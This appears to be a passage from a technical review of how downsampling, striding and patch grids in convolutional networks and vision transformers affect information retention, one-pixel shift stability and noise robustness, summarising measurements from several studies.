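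Saxe et al. (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment with the original code and again found compression. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the estimated information about the input rose throughout training. They traced the difference to the bins, using a network with a single hidden neuron that computes $\tanh(wx)$ for a random input $x$. When the weight $w$ is small, the values cluster around zero and fill only a few bins. As $w$ grows, they spread over more bins and the estimate rises. When $w$ is very large, almost every value is close to −1 or 1, so the values fill only two bins and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive values keep spreading into new bins as $w$ grows. The true mutual information is infinite for both tanh and ReLU.

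Saxe et al. also found networks that generalized well without compression and one that compressed while badly overfitting. But they confirmed part of the original idea: when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part during training, even though their information about the whole input could rise.

The argument became heated. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), which studies networks whose mutual information can be computed exactly, quotes a response to Saxe et al.: "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". Better estimators didn't settle the matter. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapted its estimators to each layer's activity and found that ReLU networks compressed from some random starting weights but not others. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural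 Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found that a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits may go through several phases of fitting and compression.

Geiger reviewed about twenty such studies and concluded that results from different estimators can't be compared, even when their plots have the same axis labels. Most of the reported compression is consistent with a geometric effect, in which the outputs shrink or cluster and so fall into the same bins. Goldfeld and colleagues directly observed outputs for images of the same class moving closer together during training. Geiger also found the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one.

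The finding in Geiger's review most relevant to downsampling is that convolutional layers seem to give each image in the dataset a different output at every stage of training. This guarantees little about how much of each image the layers retain. A layer could ignore three quarters of its input positions and still give every photograph in a dataset a different output, since no two photographs are alike in the remaining quarter.

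### A classifier that keeps everything up to its last step

i-RevNet, the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues, bears on the same dispute, because it classifies ImageNet about as well as a ResNet without discarding anything before its final averaging. Its layers split the data into two halves, $x$ and $\tilde{x}$. A block that doesn't downsample computes

$$x_{j+1} = \tilde{x}_j, \qquad \tilde{x}_{j+1} = x_j + F(\tilde{x}_j),$$

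where $F$ consists of three convolutions with ReLU. $F$ may lose information, but the block as a whole doesn't. The first output is $\tilde{x}_j$ itself, so we can compute $F(\tilde{x}_j)$ again and subtract it from the second output to get $x_j$.

Jacobsen and colleagues ran the smaller of their two networks backwards from its last feature map and recovered the ImageNet validation images with a relative error of 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the computer's rounding error. That feature map holds 150,528 values, as many as the image. The network then averages over the 7×7 grid and computes the class scores from the resulting 3,072 values.

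Many changes to the input barely move i-RevNet's features. For a typical photograph, Jacobsen and colleagues found that the largest 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 singular values of the network's Jacobian accounted for 97% of the sum of squares. Linear classifiers trained on the features of successive layers also improved with depth, much as they did for a ResNet. A measure of what a network can readily use has to account for how strongly a change in each input direction affects the features.

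### Recoverability and how to measure it

Spiridonov and colleagues introduced such a measure in October 2026. Recoverability is the fraction of the variance of a layer's input that a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. They measure it separately for each convolutional layer:

1. Run images through the network. From the layer's input, take one patch per image, consisting of the $K \times K$ positions that the kernel reads and all $C_{in}$ channels. Flatten it into a list $x$ of $d = C_{in}K^2$ numbers.
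2. Apply the layer's kernels, its batch normalization (a rescaling of each channel) and its activation function. The result is the $C_{out}$ numbers that the layer outputs at that position.
3. Fit a linear decoder by least squares to predict $x$ from these outputs.
4. Decode patches from images that played no part in the fit, and compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of } x}.$$

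A decoder that always outputs the average patch scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Spiridonov and colleagues used 40,000 patches for fitting and 8,000 for testing. Using fewer images and taking several patches from each changed the results by at most about 0.01. The method is practical for deep networks because the least-squares fit has an exact solution, and its size depends on the kernel and the number of channels, not on the height and width of the feature map.

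Recoverability can differ from the fraction of dimensions kept. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$. Averaging them discards one of the two dimensions but retains a fraction $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variance. Keeping only the first pixel also discards one dimension, but a linear decoder can partly predict the second pixel from the first, so the recoverability is $(1+\rho^2)/2$. For uncorrelated pixels, both figures are 50%. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging retains 97.5% and keeping one pixel retains 95.1%.

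### Results for nine ImageNet networks

Spiridonov and colleagues applied the method to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They compared layers with kernels larger than 1×1. Recoverability fell from about 1.0 in the first of these layers to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last in seven networks: VGG16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

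Effective compression, $k_{98}/C_{out}$, was the most consistent predictor of recoverability, ahead of depth. $k_{98}$ is the number of principal components needed to capture 98% of the variance in the layer's input patches. A layer with effective compression below 1 has enough outputs to represent nearly all the variation in its input, and recoverability in such layers was close to 1 at every depth. Nominal compression, $d/C_{out}$, which weights all input dimensions equally, predicted recoverability less well in every model.

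The 3×3 convolutions in the four blocks of ResNet-50's second residual stage show why the inputs matter. Each maps 1,152 numbers per patch to 128, so they all have the same nominal compression. In torchvision, which supplied the trained weights, the first convolution has stride 2.

| Block | Stride | Nominal compression | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
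| Second | 1 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 1 | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 1 | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The inputs to the second block's convolution vary mainly in about 450 directions, compared with about 880 for the first, so 128 outputs can capture more of their variance.

Spiridonov and colleagues measured the relationship between effective compression and recoverability with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when one quantity always falls as the other rises. Across eight networks, the correlation ranged from −0.55 in GoogLeNet to −0.91. (AlexNet has too few layers for the calculation.) Depth predicted recoverability better than effective compression did in VGG16 (−0.97) and GoogLeNet (−0.81). But in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, where layers of different types alternate, the correlations between depth and recoverability (−0.28 and −0.18) were not statistically significant.

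A high score deep in a network means only that the layer loses little of what reaches it. The last convolution of a VGG16 scored 0.98 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, a small-image dataset with 10 classes, and 0.75 when it was trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Replacing the layer's weights with random ones barely changed the average difference in score between the two networks, so the difference came from the layer's inputs. A plausible reason is that earlier layers keep fewer kinds of variation when there are fewer classes to separate. The last layer then has less to lose, even though the network as a whole may have lost more of the image.

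Comparing trained layers with random layers of the same shape separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. Spiridonov and colleagues did this for 13 models, the nine ImageNet networks and four trained on CIFAR. In 10 of the 13, the trained layers had lower recoverability on average than the random ones. The differences were mostly small, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Three of the ten decreases, including ResNet-50's −0.003, were smaller than about 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues treat as within the uncertainty of the decoder.

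Small differences can hide larger effects that cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying the kernels' singular vectors, the directions they respond to, raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 models. Copying how strongly the kernels stretch each direction lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each output is zero. In ResNet-50, these three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022. The directions learned in training therefore seem to preserve more of the input, while the uneven stretching and the zeros lose some of it.

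### What recoverability leaves out

For studying downsampling, the method's main weakness is that it doesn't account for stride. The decoder reconstructs each patch from the output at one position, so a layer would get the same score whether it computed an output at every position or at every second one. ResNet-50's strided 1×1 projection shortcuts skip three quarters of the positions, but they would probably score close to 1 on the positions they read, because they expand the channels and have no ReLU of their own. Spiridonov and colleagues did not probe these shortcuts or any pooling layers.

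The scores can also exaggerate the loss. Away from the border, nine windows of a 3×3 kernel cover each input position at stride 1, so information missing from one output may be present in its neighbours. At stride 2, an average of only 2.25 windows cover each position, which makes this less likely. In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry a block's input past its convolutions. A score of 0.38 for one convolution therefore doesn't mean the network has lost 62% of the variance.

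The same least-squares fit could measure the stride's effect if the decoder reconstructed a larger region, such as 4×4 positions, from all the outputs whose windows touch it. One would compute the layer at stride 1, fit the decoder, drop every second row and column of outputs, and refit the decoder. The fall in $R^2$ would measure the loss due to the stride alone. Pooling layers could be tested in the same way.

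The values are lower bounds, since a stronger decoder may recover more. Spiridonov and colleagues tested wider, nonlinear decoders on 20 layers, each with trained weights, random weights and weights trained for reconstruction. They set two quality standards beforehand. The first required that quadrupling the width of an already wide decoder change $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of the 60 cases, but only 63% passed. The second, a check for memorization, required decoders fitted to shuffled targets to score below 0.1 in at least 90% of cases, but only 58% passed. The first check failed only where effective compression was 1 or more, so absolute values are least certain where the loss is greatest. Comparisons between trained and random weights are more reliable, since the sign of the difference was the same with the linear and widest decoders in 18 of the 20 layers.

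Recoverability also gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most. In simplified models of four ResNet-18 layers, where mutual information can be calculated exactly, Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random filters at four noise levels. In 6 of the 16 comparisons, the filters with the higher recoverability carried less information. The two measures disagree because mutual information also reflects faint variations that contribute little to the variance. This could matter for brittleness, since an adversarial perturbation is faint and may lie in directions that hardly affect recoverability.

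Spiridonov and colleagues did not test robustness, for example by measuring whether predictions change under shifts, noise or adversarial perturbations. They used noise only in the simplified models, where it makes the mutual information finite. Their results identify layers that compress their inputs heavily, but provide no evidence that those layers make a network brittle.

### Testing what survives several layers

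Recoverability describes a single layer. To test whether information survives a whole network, one can train the network on a task that requires that information. Ribeiro and Schön did this with the 400 wave patterns described earlier, which aliasing should make hard to tell apart. Each image is the product of a vertical and a horizontal cosine wave with random phases, plus random noise between $-A/2$ and $A/2$ at every pixel. Each frequency takes one of 20 evenly spaced values from 0 up to, but not including, $\pi$, and the network has to predict both frequencies.

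Subsampling the image itself twice by a factor of two would make most of these patterns indistinguishable. By the folding formula, the 20 frequencies in each direction would collapse into 6 groups, leaving 36 groups for the 400 classes, so even a perfect classifier could get no more than 9% right. The 20-layer ResNet also downsamples twice, yet it reaches 99.2% accuracy with $A = 1$.

Ribeiro and Schön also compared the ResNets with fully connected networks, which don't downsample but did worse. That comparison is less informative, because fully connected networks don't share weights between positions and had only 20,000 training images. Ribeiro and Schön also mention an earlier experiment with one-dimensional signals, in which a convolutional network failed to separate frequencies. They suspect it failed because it had too few channels. Their own result shows what a network can preserve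 when its training rewards it. Training a classifier on photographs doesn't reward keeping every frequency, so the classifier may preserve less.

Feature inversion can test such a classifier without retraining it. An optimizer searches for an input that produces the same features at some layer as a given image. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, did this for 64 ImageNet photographs with VGG19 and two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. They also added random noise to the features before the search. They measured the change as correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and altered values. Identical patterns have a distance of 0, and unrelated ones about 1.

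Onoo and colleagues recovered images from the lower and middle layers of VGG19 to within a correlation distance of 0.1, even when noise had moved the features by 0.7. One of the layers they inverted comes after two max-pooling steps, so enough information survived those steps to reconstruct a recognizable photograph. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP gave similar results. For reconstruction to tolerate this much noise, many features must carry overlapping information about the same pixels.

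However, an inverted image can make a layer look better than it is. The search often includes a preference for natural-looking images, which can fill in detail that the features don't contain, although Onoo and colleagues found the same pattern without that preference. The optimizer also uses all the features at once and can take many steps to combine them, whereas the classifier has only its remaining layers and learned weights, so it may ignore evidence that inversion recovers. And because the noise in the experiment was random, a much smaller change to the features, found by search, might still alter the prediction.

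## Testing a model with one-pixel shifts

A shift test gives a model an image and a copy of it moved by about one pixel, then compares the two outputs. It doesn't require the model's weights or the images' correct labels. The result depends heavily on how the test moves the image, what it counts as a change and which images it uses. Published failure rates for ResNet-50 under one-pixel shifts range from 5.5% to 54%.

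### Moving the image

Shifting an image leaves a gap along one edge. One way to fill it is a cyclic shift, which uses the pixels pushed off the opposite edge. Zhang used cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10, together with convolutions that also wrap around, so any difference in the output had to come from the network rather than the border. The drawback is that cyclic shifts create an unnatural seam where the image's opposite edges meet.

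A crop shift cuts two overlapping windows out of a larger picture. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, resized ImageNet photographs to 256×256 pixels, cut out a 224×224 window and moved it by one pixel, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. The image loses one column of pixels and gains a new one on the other side. The two inputs therefore differ in content, though the new column makes up less than half a percent of the image.

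Embedding shrinks the picture and moves it around inside a larger frame, so no part of it is lost in the shift. However, the framed image may look unlike anything in the training set. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel need interpolation, which can also alter the picture. For a half-pixel shift, bilinear interpolation replaces each pixel with the mean of two neighbours, the same weak blur as in average pooling.

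A model that passes one of these tests can fail another. Shifman and Weiss tested AFC, a convolutional network designed to give the same output after any cyclic shift, and found that crop shifts of at most one pixel could still change its predicted class for 2.7% of images. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) compared several transformers under crop shifts of up to six pixels and bilinear shifts of up to one pixel. The plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy under crop shifts, but it did better under bilinear shifts than three standard models that combine transformers with features of convolutional networks.

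### Counting the changes

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class of image $x$, and let $T_\Delta x$ be the image shifted by $\Delta$. Shift consistency is the probability, over images and random shifts, that the class stays the same:

$$\text{consistency} = P_{x,\Delta}\left[f(T_\Delta x) = f(x)\right].$$

The top-1 change rate is 1 minus this number. A stricter measure is the share of images whose class survives every shift in a set $D$:

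$$\text{worst-case robustness} = P_x\left[f(T_\Delta x) = f(x) \text{ for all } \Delta \in D\right].$$

Neither measure depends on whether the prediction is correct. Michaeli and Soudry report the share of images that a model classifies correctly at every shift, which can't exceed its ordinary accuracy. XCiT-Small, a transformer whose attention compares channels instead of positions, had an accuracy of 82.0% and a consistency of 91.4% under random cyclic shifts. It classified only 70.9% of images correctly at all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. With half-pixel steps, the share was slightly higher, 71.3%, probably because the 169 shifts then extended only three pixels.

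A classifier's answer can stay the same while its internal description of the image changes, which matters when other software uses that description. Shifman and Weiss therefore used the vector each network computes for an image to find the closest of 1,300 other images of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed which image was closest. The table gives the share of images for which each output changed under shifts of at most one pixel. ConvNeXt-L is a large convolutional network, OpenCLIP was trained on two billion pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels.

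| Model | Class, random shift | Class, worst shift | Closest image, random shift | Closest image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 18.0% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 10.2% |

Changing only the measure changes ResNet-50's result by a factor of ten. With shifts of up to nine pixels, its predicted class changes more often, at a rate of 8.4% for a random shift and 30.2% for the worst one. The closest-image test is strict because two of the 1,300 images may be almost equally close to the vector, so a tiny movement can change which one is closest. The test detects that the vector moved but doesn't measure how far.

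There are eight ways to shift an image by at most one pixel, including diagonally. If each changed ResNet-50's answer independently 5.5% of the time, the rate for a random shift, at least one would change it for about 36% of images. The measured figure for the worst shift is 13.6%, so the failures are concentrated in a minority of images where several different shifts change the answer.

The score also depends on the choice of images and dataset. Shifman and Weiss used 1,000 photographs in which every possible crop contains the object, so no shift pushed it out of view. Mouton and colleagues counted only images that every network in a comparison had classified correctly before the shift. Michaeli and Soudry measured a consistency of 98.4% for XCiT-Small after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 images, a change rate of 5.5% has a standard error of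 about 0.7 percentage points, so a difference of one point between two models may be due to chance.

For a trained ImageNet classifier, a reasonable test has four steps:

1. Resize each image to 256×256, cut out the central 224×224 window, and record the predicted class and its probability.
2. Move the window by one pixel in each of the eight directions and record the same two values.
3. Compute the average share of changed classes, the share of images for which at least one shift changes the class, and the average absolute change in the probability of the original class.
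4. Starting with the window at the left edge, move it one pixel at a time up to 32 pixels, and plot the change in the output against the shift.

If the change in step 4 drops at multiples of the total stride or the patch size, the downsampling grid is probably involved. The average change in probability in step 3 helps separate real instability from near-ties, where a negligible change can swap the top two classes.

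### The founding study

Azulay and Weiss, whose study came out in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019, tested six trained networks. They took VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 from the software package Keras, and VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 from PyTorch. They used 1,000 random ImageNet validation images and four protocols:

- **Crop:** choose a square of random size and position in the original photograph, move it diagonally by one pixel, and resize both squares to the network's input size.
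- **Black frame:** shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random in a black 224×224 frame, and move it by one pixel.
- **Filled frame:** do the same, but fill the frame with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph.
- **Rescaling:** keep the photograph in place in the black frame and enlarge it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101.

The crop protocol shifts the square before resizing it, so if the square is larger than the network's input, resizing reduces the shift to less than a pixel. The table gives the top-1 change rate and the mean absolute change in the probability of the top class for the five networks whose exact figures the paper lists.

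| Network | Class changes, crop | Class changes, black frame | Probability change, crop | Probability change, black frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 0.038 | 0.06 |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.086 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 0.058 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 0.045 | 0.079 |

The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from small pictures embedded in large frames. For crops, which resemble the training images, the rates are between 5% and 14%. When Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded picture, the rate for the more modern networks fell from about 30% at 100 pixels to about 10% near 220 pixels, so the unfamiliar size seems to account for much of the effect.

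The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same total stride, but the Keras version's prediction changed more than twice as often on crops, so total stride alone can't explain the difference. The versions may differ in their weights, image preprocessing and exact stride placement, and the study doesn't separate these factors.

### When global averaging cancels a shift

A stride can prevent global average pooling from cancelling the effect of a shift. Max pooling with window and stride 2 turns Zhang's row of eight pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, into 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is shifted by one pixel, the output is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the global average rises from 0.5 to 1.

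Azulay and Weiss state a condition under which it would. Let $r(x)$ be the response of a feature detector at position $x$ when computed with stride 1, and let $x_i$ be the positions that remain after subsampling. They call the response shiftable if one can interpolate every value from the samples with a fixed function $B$:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\,r(x_i).$$

Their claim is that the sum of the samples, and hence their average, then stays the same when the image moves. To prove it, sum both sides over all positions $x$ and change the order of summation:

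$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i).$$

The inner sum $K$ is the same for every $i$, because moving $B$ by $x_i$ only changes the order of the terms. The left side is the sum of the stride-1 responses. Shifting the image moves these responses without changing them, so their sum stays the same, apart from effects at the border. If the interpolation formula also holds for the shifted image, then $K \sum_i r(x_i)$ also stays the same. Dividing by $K$ shows that $\sum_i r(x_i)$ does too, which completes the proof.

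The sampling theorem supplies such a function $B$ whenever the response contains only frequencies below the limit for the stride. The pooled row in the example violates this. At stride 1, max pooling outputs 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, which is the sum of a constant and two waves:

$$r[n] = 0.75 - 0.5\cos(\pi n/2) - 0.25\cos(\pi n).$$

The last wave is −0.25 at every even position and +0.25 at every odd position, so after subsampling it looks like a change in overall brightness. This exactly accounts for the averages of 0.5 and 1.

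The folding formula shows that the average can be stable without full shiftability. At frequency zero, the formula gives $D(0) = \frac{1}{2}[X(0) + X(\pi)]$ for the original row and $\frac{1}{2}[X(0) - X(\pi)]$ after a one-pixel shift. These are equal when $X(\pi) = 0$, so at stride 2 the average is then stable even if other frequencies alias.

In a real network, however, further layers come between the stride and the average. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright pixel, blurred with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 before subsampling by two. In one position the samples are 0, 4, 4, 0, and after a one-pixel shift they are 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, as the claim predicts. But a ReLU that outputs zero for anything below 5 would then turn the first set of samples into all zeros and leave one positive value in the second. They show that the same thing can happen with an ideal filter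 that removes every frequency above the limit. The stability of a network with strides therefore depends on its learned weights as well as its filters.

Removing all strides avoids the problem, as experiments with small networks have shown. Azulay and Weiss trained two similar networks on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, but only the one without subsampling classified each picture the same way after every shift, even for shrunken pictures in black frames, which its training set did not contain. Mouton and colleagues measured a top-1 change rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 for a network with global average pooling and no subsampling, as long as the picture stayed within the frame. Removing all strides is impractical for larger images because it takes too much computation.

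### Finding where the stability is lost

Zhang applied the same test to each layer of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, comparing the feature map of a shifted image with the shifted feature map of the original image. He measured each max-pooling layer just before and just after its subsampling. Every layer before the first subsampling was perfectly equivariant. After it, equivariance held only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, and each further subsampling doubled that multiple. Only subsampling separates the two measurements in each pooling layer, so this is direct evidence that the stride causes the loss of equivariance in the feature maps.

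Information lost in downsampling may not change a network's prediction. Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features of intermediate layers in three networks and shifted the image crop by one pixel. For early layers, the predicted class changed less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. They attribute the rise to subsampling and nonlinearities together. Deeper layers come after more of both, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

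Mouton and colleagues also tested their argument that strides can help if enough pooling comes first. They trained small networks without global average pooling on CIFAR-10 and shifted the images by up to 10 pixels. They then computed the cosine similarity between the outputs for the original and shifted images, where 1 means the two output vectors point in the same direction.

| Max-pooling window | Total stride 1 | Total stride 2 | Total stride 4 | Total stride 8 |
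|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.630 | 0.554 | 0.622 | 0.610 |
| 3×3 | 0.598 | 0.635 | 0.674 | 0.660 |
| 4×4 | 0.595 | 0.683 | 0.759 | 0.762 |
| 5×5 | 0.618 | 0.731 | 0.789 | 0.791 |

The networks with strides were all less stable than the one without when the windows were 2×2. They were all more stable with larger windows, as expected from the argument. These networks don't use global averaging, so the final layer has separate weights for each position, and it matters how far a pattern moves on the output grid. An architecture with more strides therefore isn't always more brittle, and a model has to be tested as a whole.

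### Why training on shifted images is not enough

Azulay and Weiss propose that networks are also brittle because they may learn to ignore shifts only in images that look like their training images. Networks for ImageNet train on random crops, so a photograph and its one-pixel shift are equally likely to occur in training. The training loss therefore favors giving both the same class, but only for photographs in the training set.

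ImageNet photographs also tend to look alike. For example, almost all the pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre. Azulay and Weiss call this the photographer's bias. To test its effect, they measured an image's typicality as the correlation between its ResNet-50 features and those of its ten most similar training images. The top-1 change rate after a one-pixel crop shift was close to zero for the most typical images but approached 30% for the least typical, even though training had included random crops. Three different networks failed at similar rates on images of similar typicality, which suggests that the cause lies in the training data they shared.

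Unusual images may be more sensitive to shifts partly because they are harder to classify, so the top two classes are nearly tied and a small change can swap them. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The probability of the top class also changed more, on average, for unusual images. And Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted other networks' sensitivity less well than typicality did.

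A more direct test compared three ResNet-50s trained on different versions of CIFAR-10: one without shifted images, one with images shrunk and placed at random in a black frame, and one with images enlarged and cropped. The added images improved stability mainly for the range of sizes they covered. On handwritten digits, which vary much less than photographs, Mouton and colleagues obtained a large improvement by training on digits shifted by up to 8 pixels. The cosine similarity was at least 0.97 for all their networks, whereas without such training it had been below 0.45 for shifts of up to 10 pixels.

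More data doesn't remove the problem either. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-text pairs, but a random one-pixel shift changed its predicted class about as often as it did for ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet alone. DINOv2's predicted class changed less than half as often, but for 15% of photographs the shift still changed which other image had the closest vector.

The two causes are compatible, since striding makes the feature maps depend on the image's position relative to the grid, and training determines how much the classifier reacts to the resulting changes. This would explain why the same network can be almost perfectly stable on typical photographs and unstable on small pictures in black frames.

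### The patch grid in vision transformers

Vision transformers have the same problem at the input, because patch embedding has a stride of one whole patch. If the image moves sideways by one pixel, every 16×16 patch loses one column of pixels and gains another. The patches keep their contents only if the image moves by a whole patch. Even then the output may change, because most vision transformers add a position-dependent vector to each token, as Michaeli and Soudry point out.

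Shifman and Weiss moved a crop across photographs in steps of one pixel and plotted the probability that DINOv2 assigned to the correct class. In several examples the probability rose and fell repeatedly. They attribute these oscillations to the non-overlapping patches into which the model divides each image.

Later layers can remove much of the difference that the patch grid introduces. *ResVision* (2026) tested an image encoder with a striped pattern, shifted by half a period so that the light and dark stripes changed places. At four periods per 32 pixels, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the original and shifted patterns was 1.634 for the patch embeddings and 0.047 after the full encoder. Swapping light and dark reverses the sign of everything in the pattern except its average brightness, and a linear embedding preserves this reversal, so a distance of up to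 2 is expected at the patch embeddings. The 0.047 is hard to judge on its own because the final vectors of unrelated images may also be close together. Zhang handled this by comparing each distance with the average distance between two different images.

The patch grid matters most for tasks that need an answer at every pixel, such as segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, studied this in June 2026. He defines the phase as the offset $\phi = (d_x, d_y)$ between the patch grid and the image. With patch size $P$, each component can range from 0 to $P - 1$, which gives 256 possible phases for 16×16 patches. To measure instability, one computes the features $F_{\phi_k}(p)$ at pixel $p$ for $K$ different phases, moves them back to the original coordinates and takes their variance:

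$$\sigma^2(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\|F_{\phi_k}(p) - \bar{F}(p)\right\|^2,$$

where $\bar{F}(p)$ is their mean. A variance of zero means that the position of the grid has no effect at that pixel.

Ercan's remedy, phase marginalization, runs an unchanged model at several phases and averages the aligned outputs. The standard version uses four phases: no offset, a half-patch horizontal offset, a half-patch vertical offset, and both offsets together. He tested it with DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

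| Task and dataset | Model | One phase | Four phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, trained on GTA5, tested on Cityscapes | DINOv3 | 51.94 | 52.76 |
| Segmentation, trained on SYNTHIA, tested on Cityscapes | DINOv3 | 36.00 | 36.88 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | DINOv3 | 48.82 | 49.58 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | DINOv2 | 43.77 | 45.16 |
| Depth error, NYU Depth v2 (lower is better) | DINOv3 | 0.6506 | 0.6277 |
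| Matching points between images, HPatches | DINOv3 | 39.02 | 39.98 |
| Matching points between images, HPatches | DINOv2 | 24.43 | 28.18 |

All of these results improved, mostly by about one point. But averaging several predictions often helps no matter why they differ, so Ercan also compared methods that run the model four times on shifted images. On Cityscapes, a single run scored 52.90, random shifts smaller than a patch 53.00, shifts by whole pixels 53.22 and the four regular phases 53.53. The regular phases therefore beat a single run by 0.63 and the best alternative, whole-pixel shifts, by about half as much.

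This comparison mainly tests whether evenly spaced phases work better than irregular ones, because random shifts smaller than a patch also change the phase. Shifts by exact multiples of the patch size would be a better control for isolating the effect of the patch grid, since they leave the phase unchanged. If four such shifts helped just as much, the gain would come from averaging alone.

Ercan expected the phase to matter most near the boundaries between regions, where a patch is likely to contain several classes. The evidence is mixed. For the GTA5-trained DINOv3 model, the overall score rose by 0.82 points, while the score rose by 0.97 within 5 pixels of a boundary but only 0.69 within 3 pixels. For DINOv2, both boundary scores rose more than the overall score.

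Using four phases takes 88 milliseconds per image instead of 21. Eight phases gave no further improvement, and sixteen added 0.05 points but took 347 milliseconds per image. Learning weights for the phases improved segmentation on SYNTHIA and ADE20K but worsened depth estimation and point matching. Averaging the patch embeddings before the transformer, so that the transformer runs only once, reduced the GTA5-trained DINOv3 model's score from 51.94 to 44.48.

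## Testing a model with random noise

A noise test adds random noise to an image, usually Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, without moving the image on the sampling grid as a shift test does. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2026), which compared 1,174 pretrained models, found that average pooling makes models more robust to such noise. But Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, found that networks become more sensitive to noise as they learn to pool. Both findings can be true, because a ReLU before the pooling gives zero-mean noise a positive mean, which averaging can't remove.

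### What filters and pooling do to noise

If every input value carries independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted sum of the inputs carries noise of variance $\gamma\sigma^2$, where the noise gain $\gamma$ is the sum of the squared weights. For a $k \times k$ kernel that averages its window, every weight is $1/k^2$, so

$$\gamma = k^2 \cdot \left(\frac{1}{k^2}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

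A 3×3 average leaves a ninth of the noise variance, and a 7×7 average leaves one forty-ninth. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* proves that the noise gain of a network's first $k \times k$ kernel falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$, up to a constant, if the kernel is low-pass. Low-pass here means that the kernel's response to a wave of frequency $\omega$ stays below $(1 + \beta k |\omega|)^{-1-\delta}$ for some positive constants $\beta$ and $\delta$.

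A trained first layer may not meet this condition. Tomasini and colleagues examined VGG networks trained on ImageNet and found that the filters became mostly low-frequency in every layer except the first. The edge-detecting kernel (−1, 1) has a gain of 2, so it doubles the noise variance. A large kernel doesn't always reduce noise either, since a 7×7 kernel with one weight of 1 and 48 zeros passes all of it. The gain doesn't depend on the signs of the weights, so a large edge detector can still reduce noise. One that subtracts the average of one half of its window from the average of the other half has a gain of $4/k^2$, which shrinks with size. For a trained model, one can skip the bound, add up the squared weights of each first-layer kernel, and compare the resulting noise variance with the variance of that kernel's output on clean images.

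The bound for downsampling follows from the same argument. If an anti-aliasing filter grows in proportion to the stride $s$, the noise variance of each output falls as $1/s^2$. In simulations with a simple averaging filter, the output noise variance was 0.250 times the input variance at stride 2, 0.062 times at stride 4 and 0.016 times at stride 8. The researchers use this bound to explain why models with smaller input images resist noise better. The explanation applies only to noise present before the image is resized, because resizing can't average out noise added afterwards.

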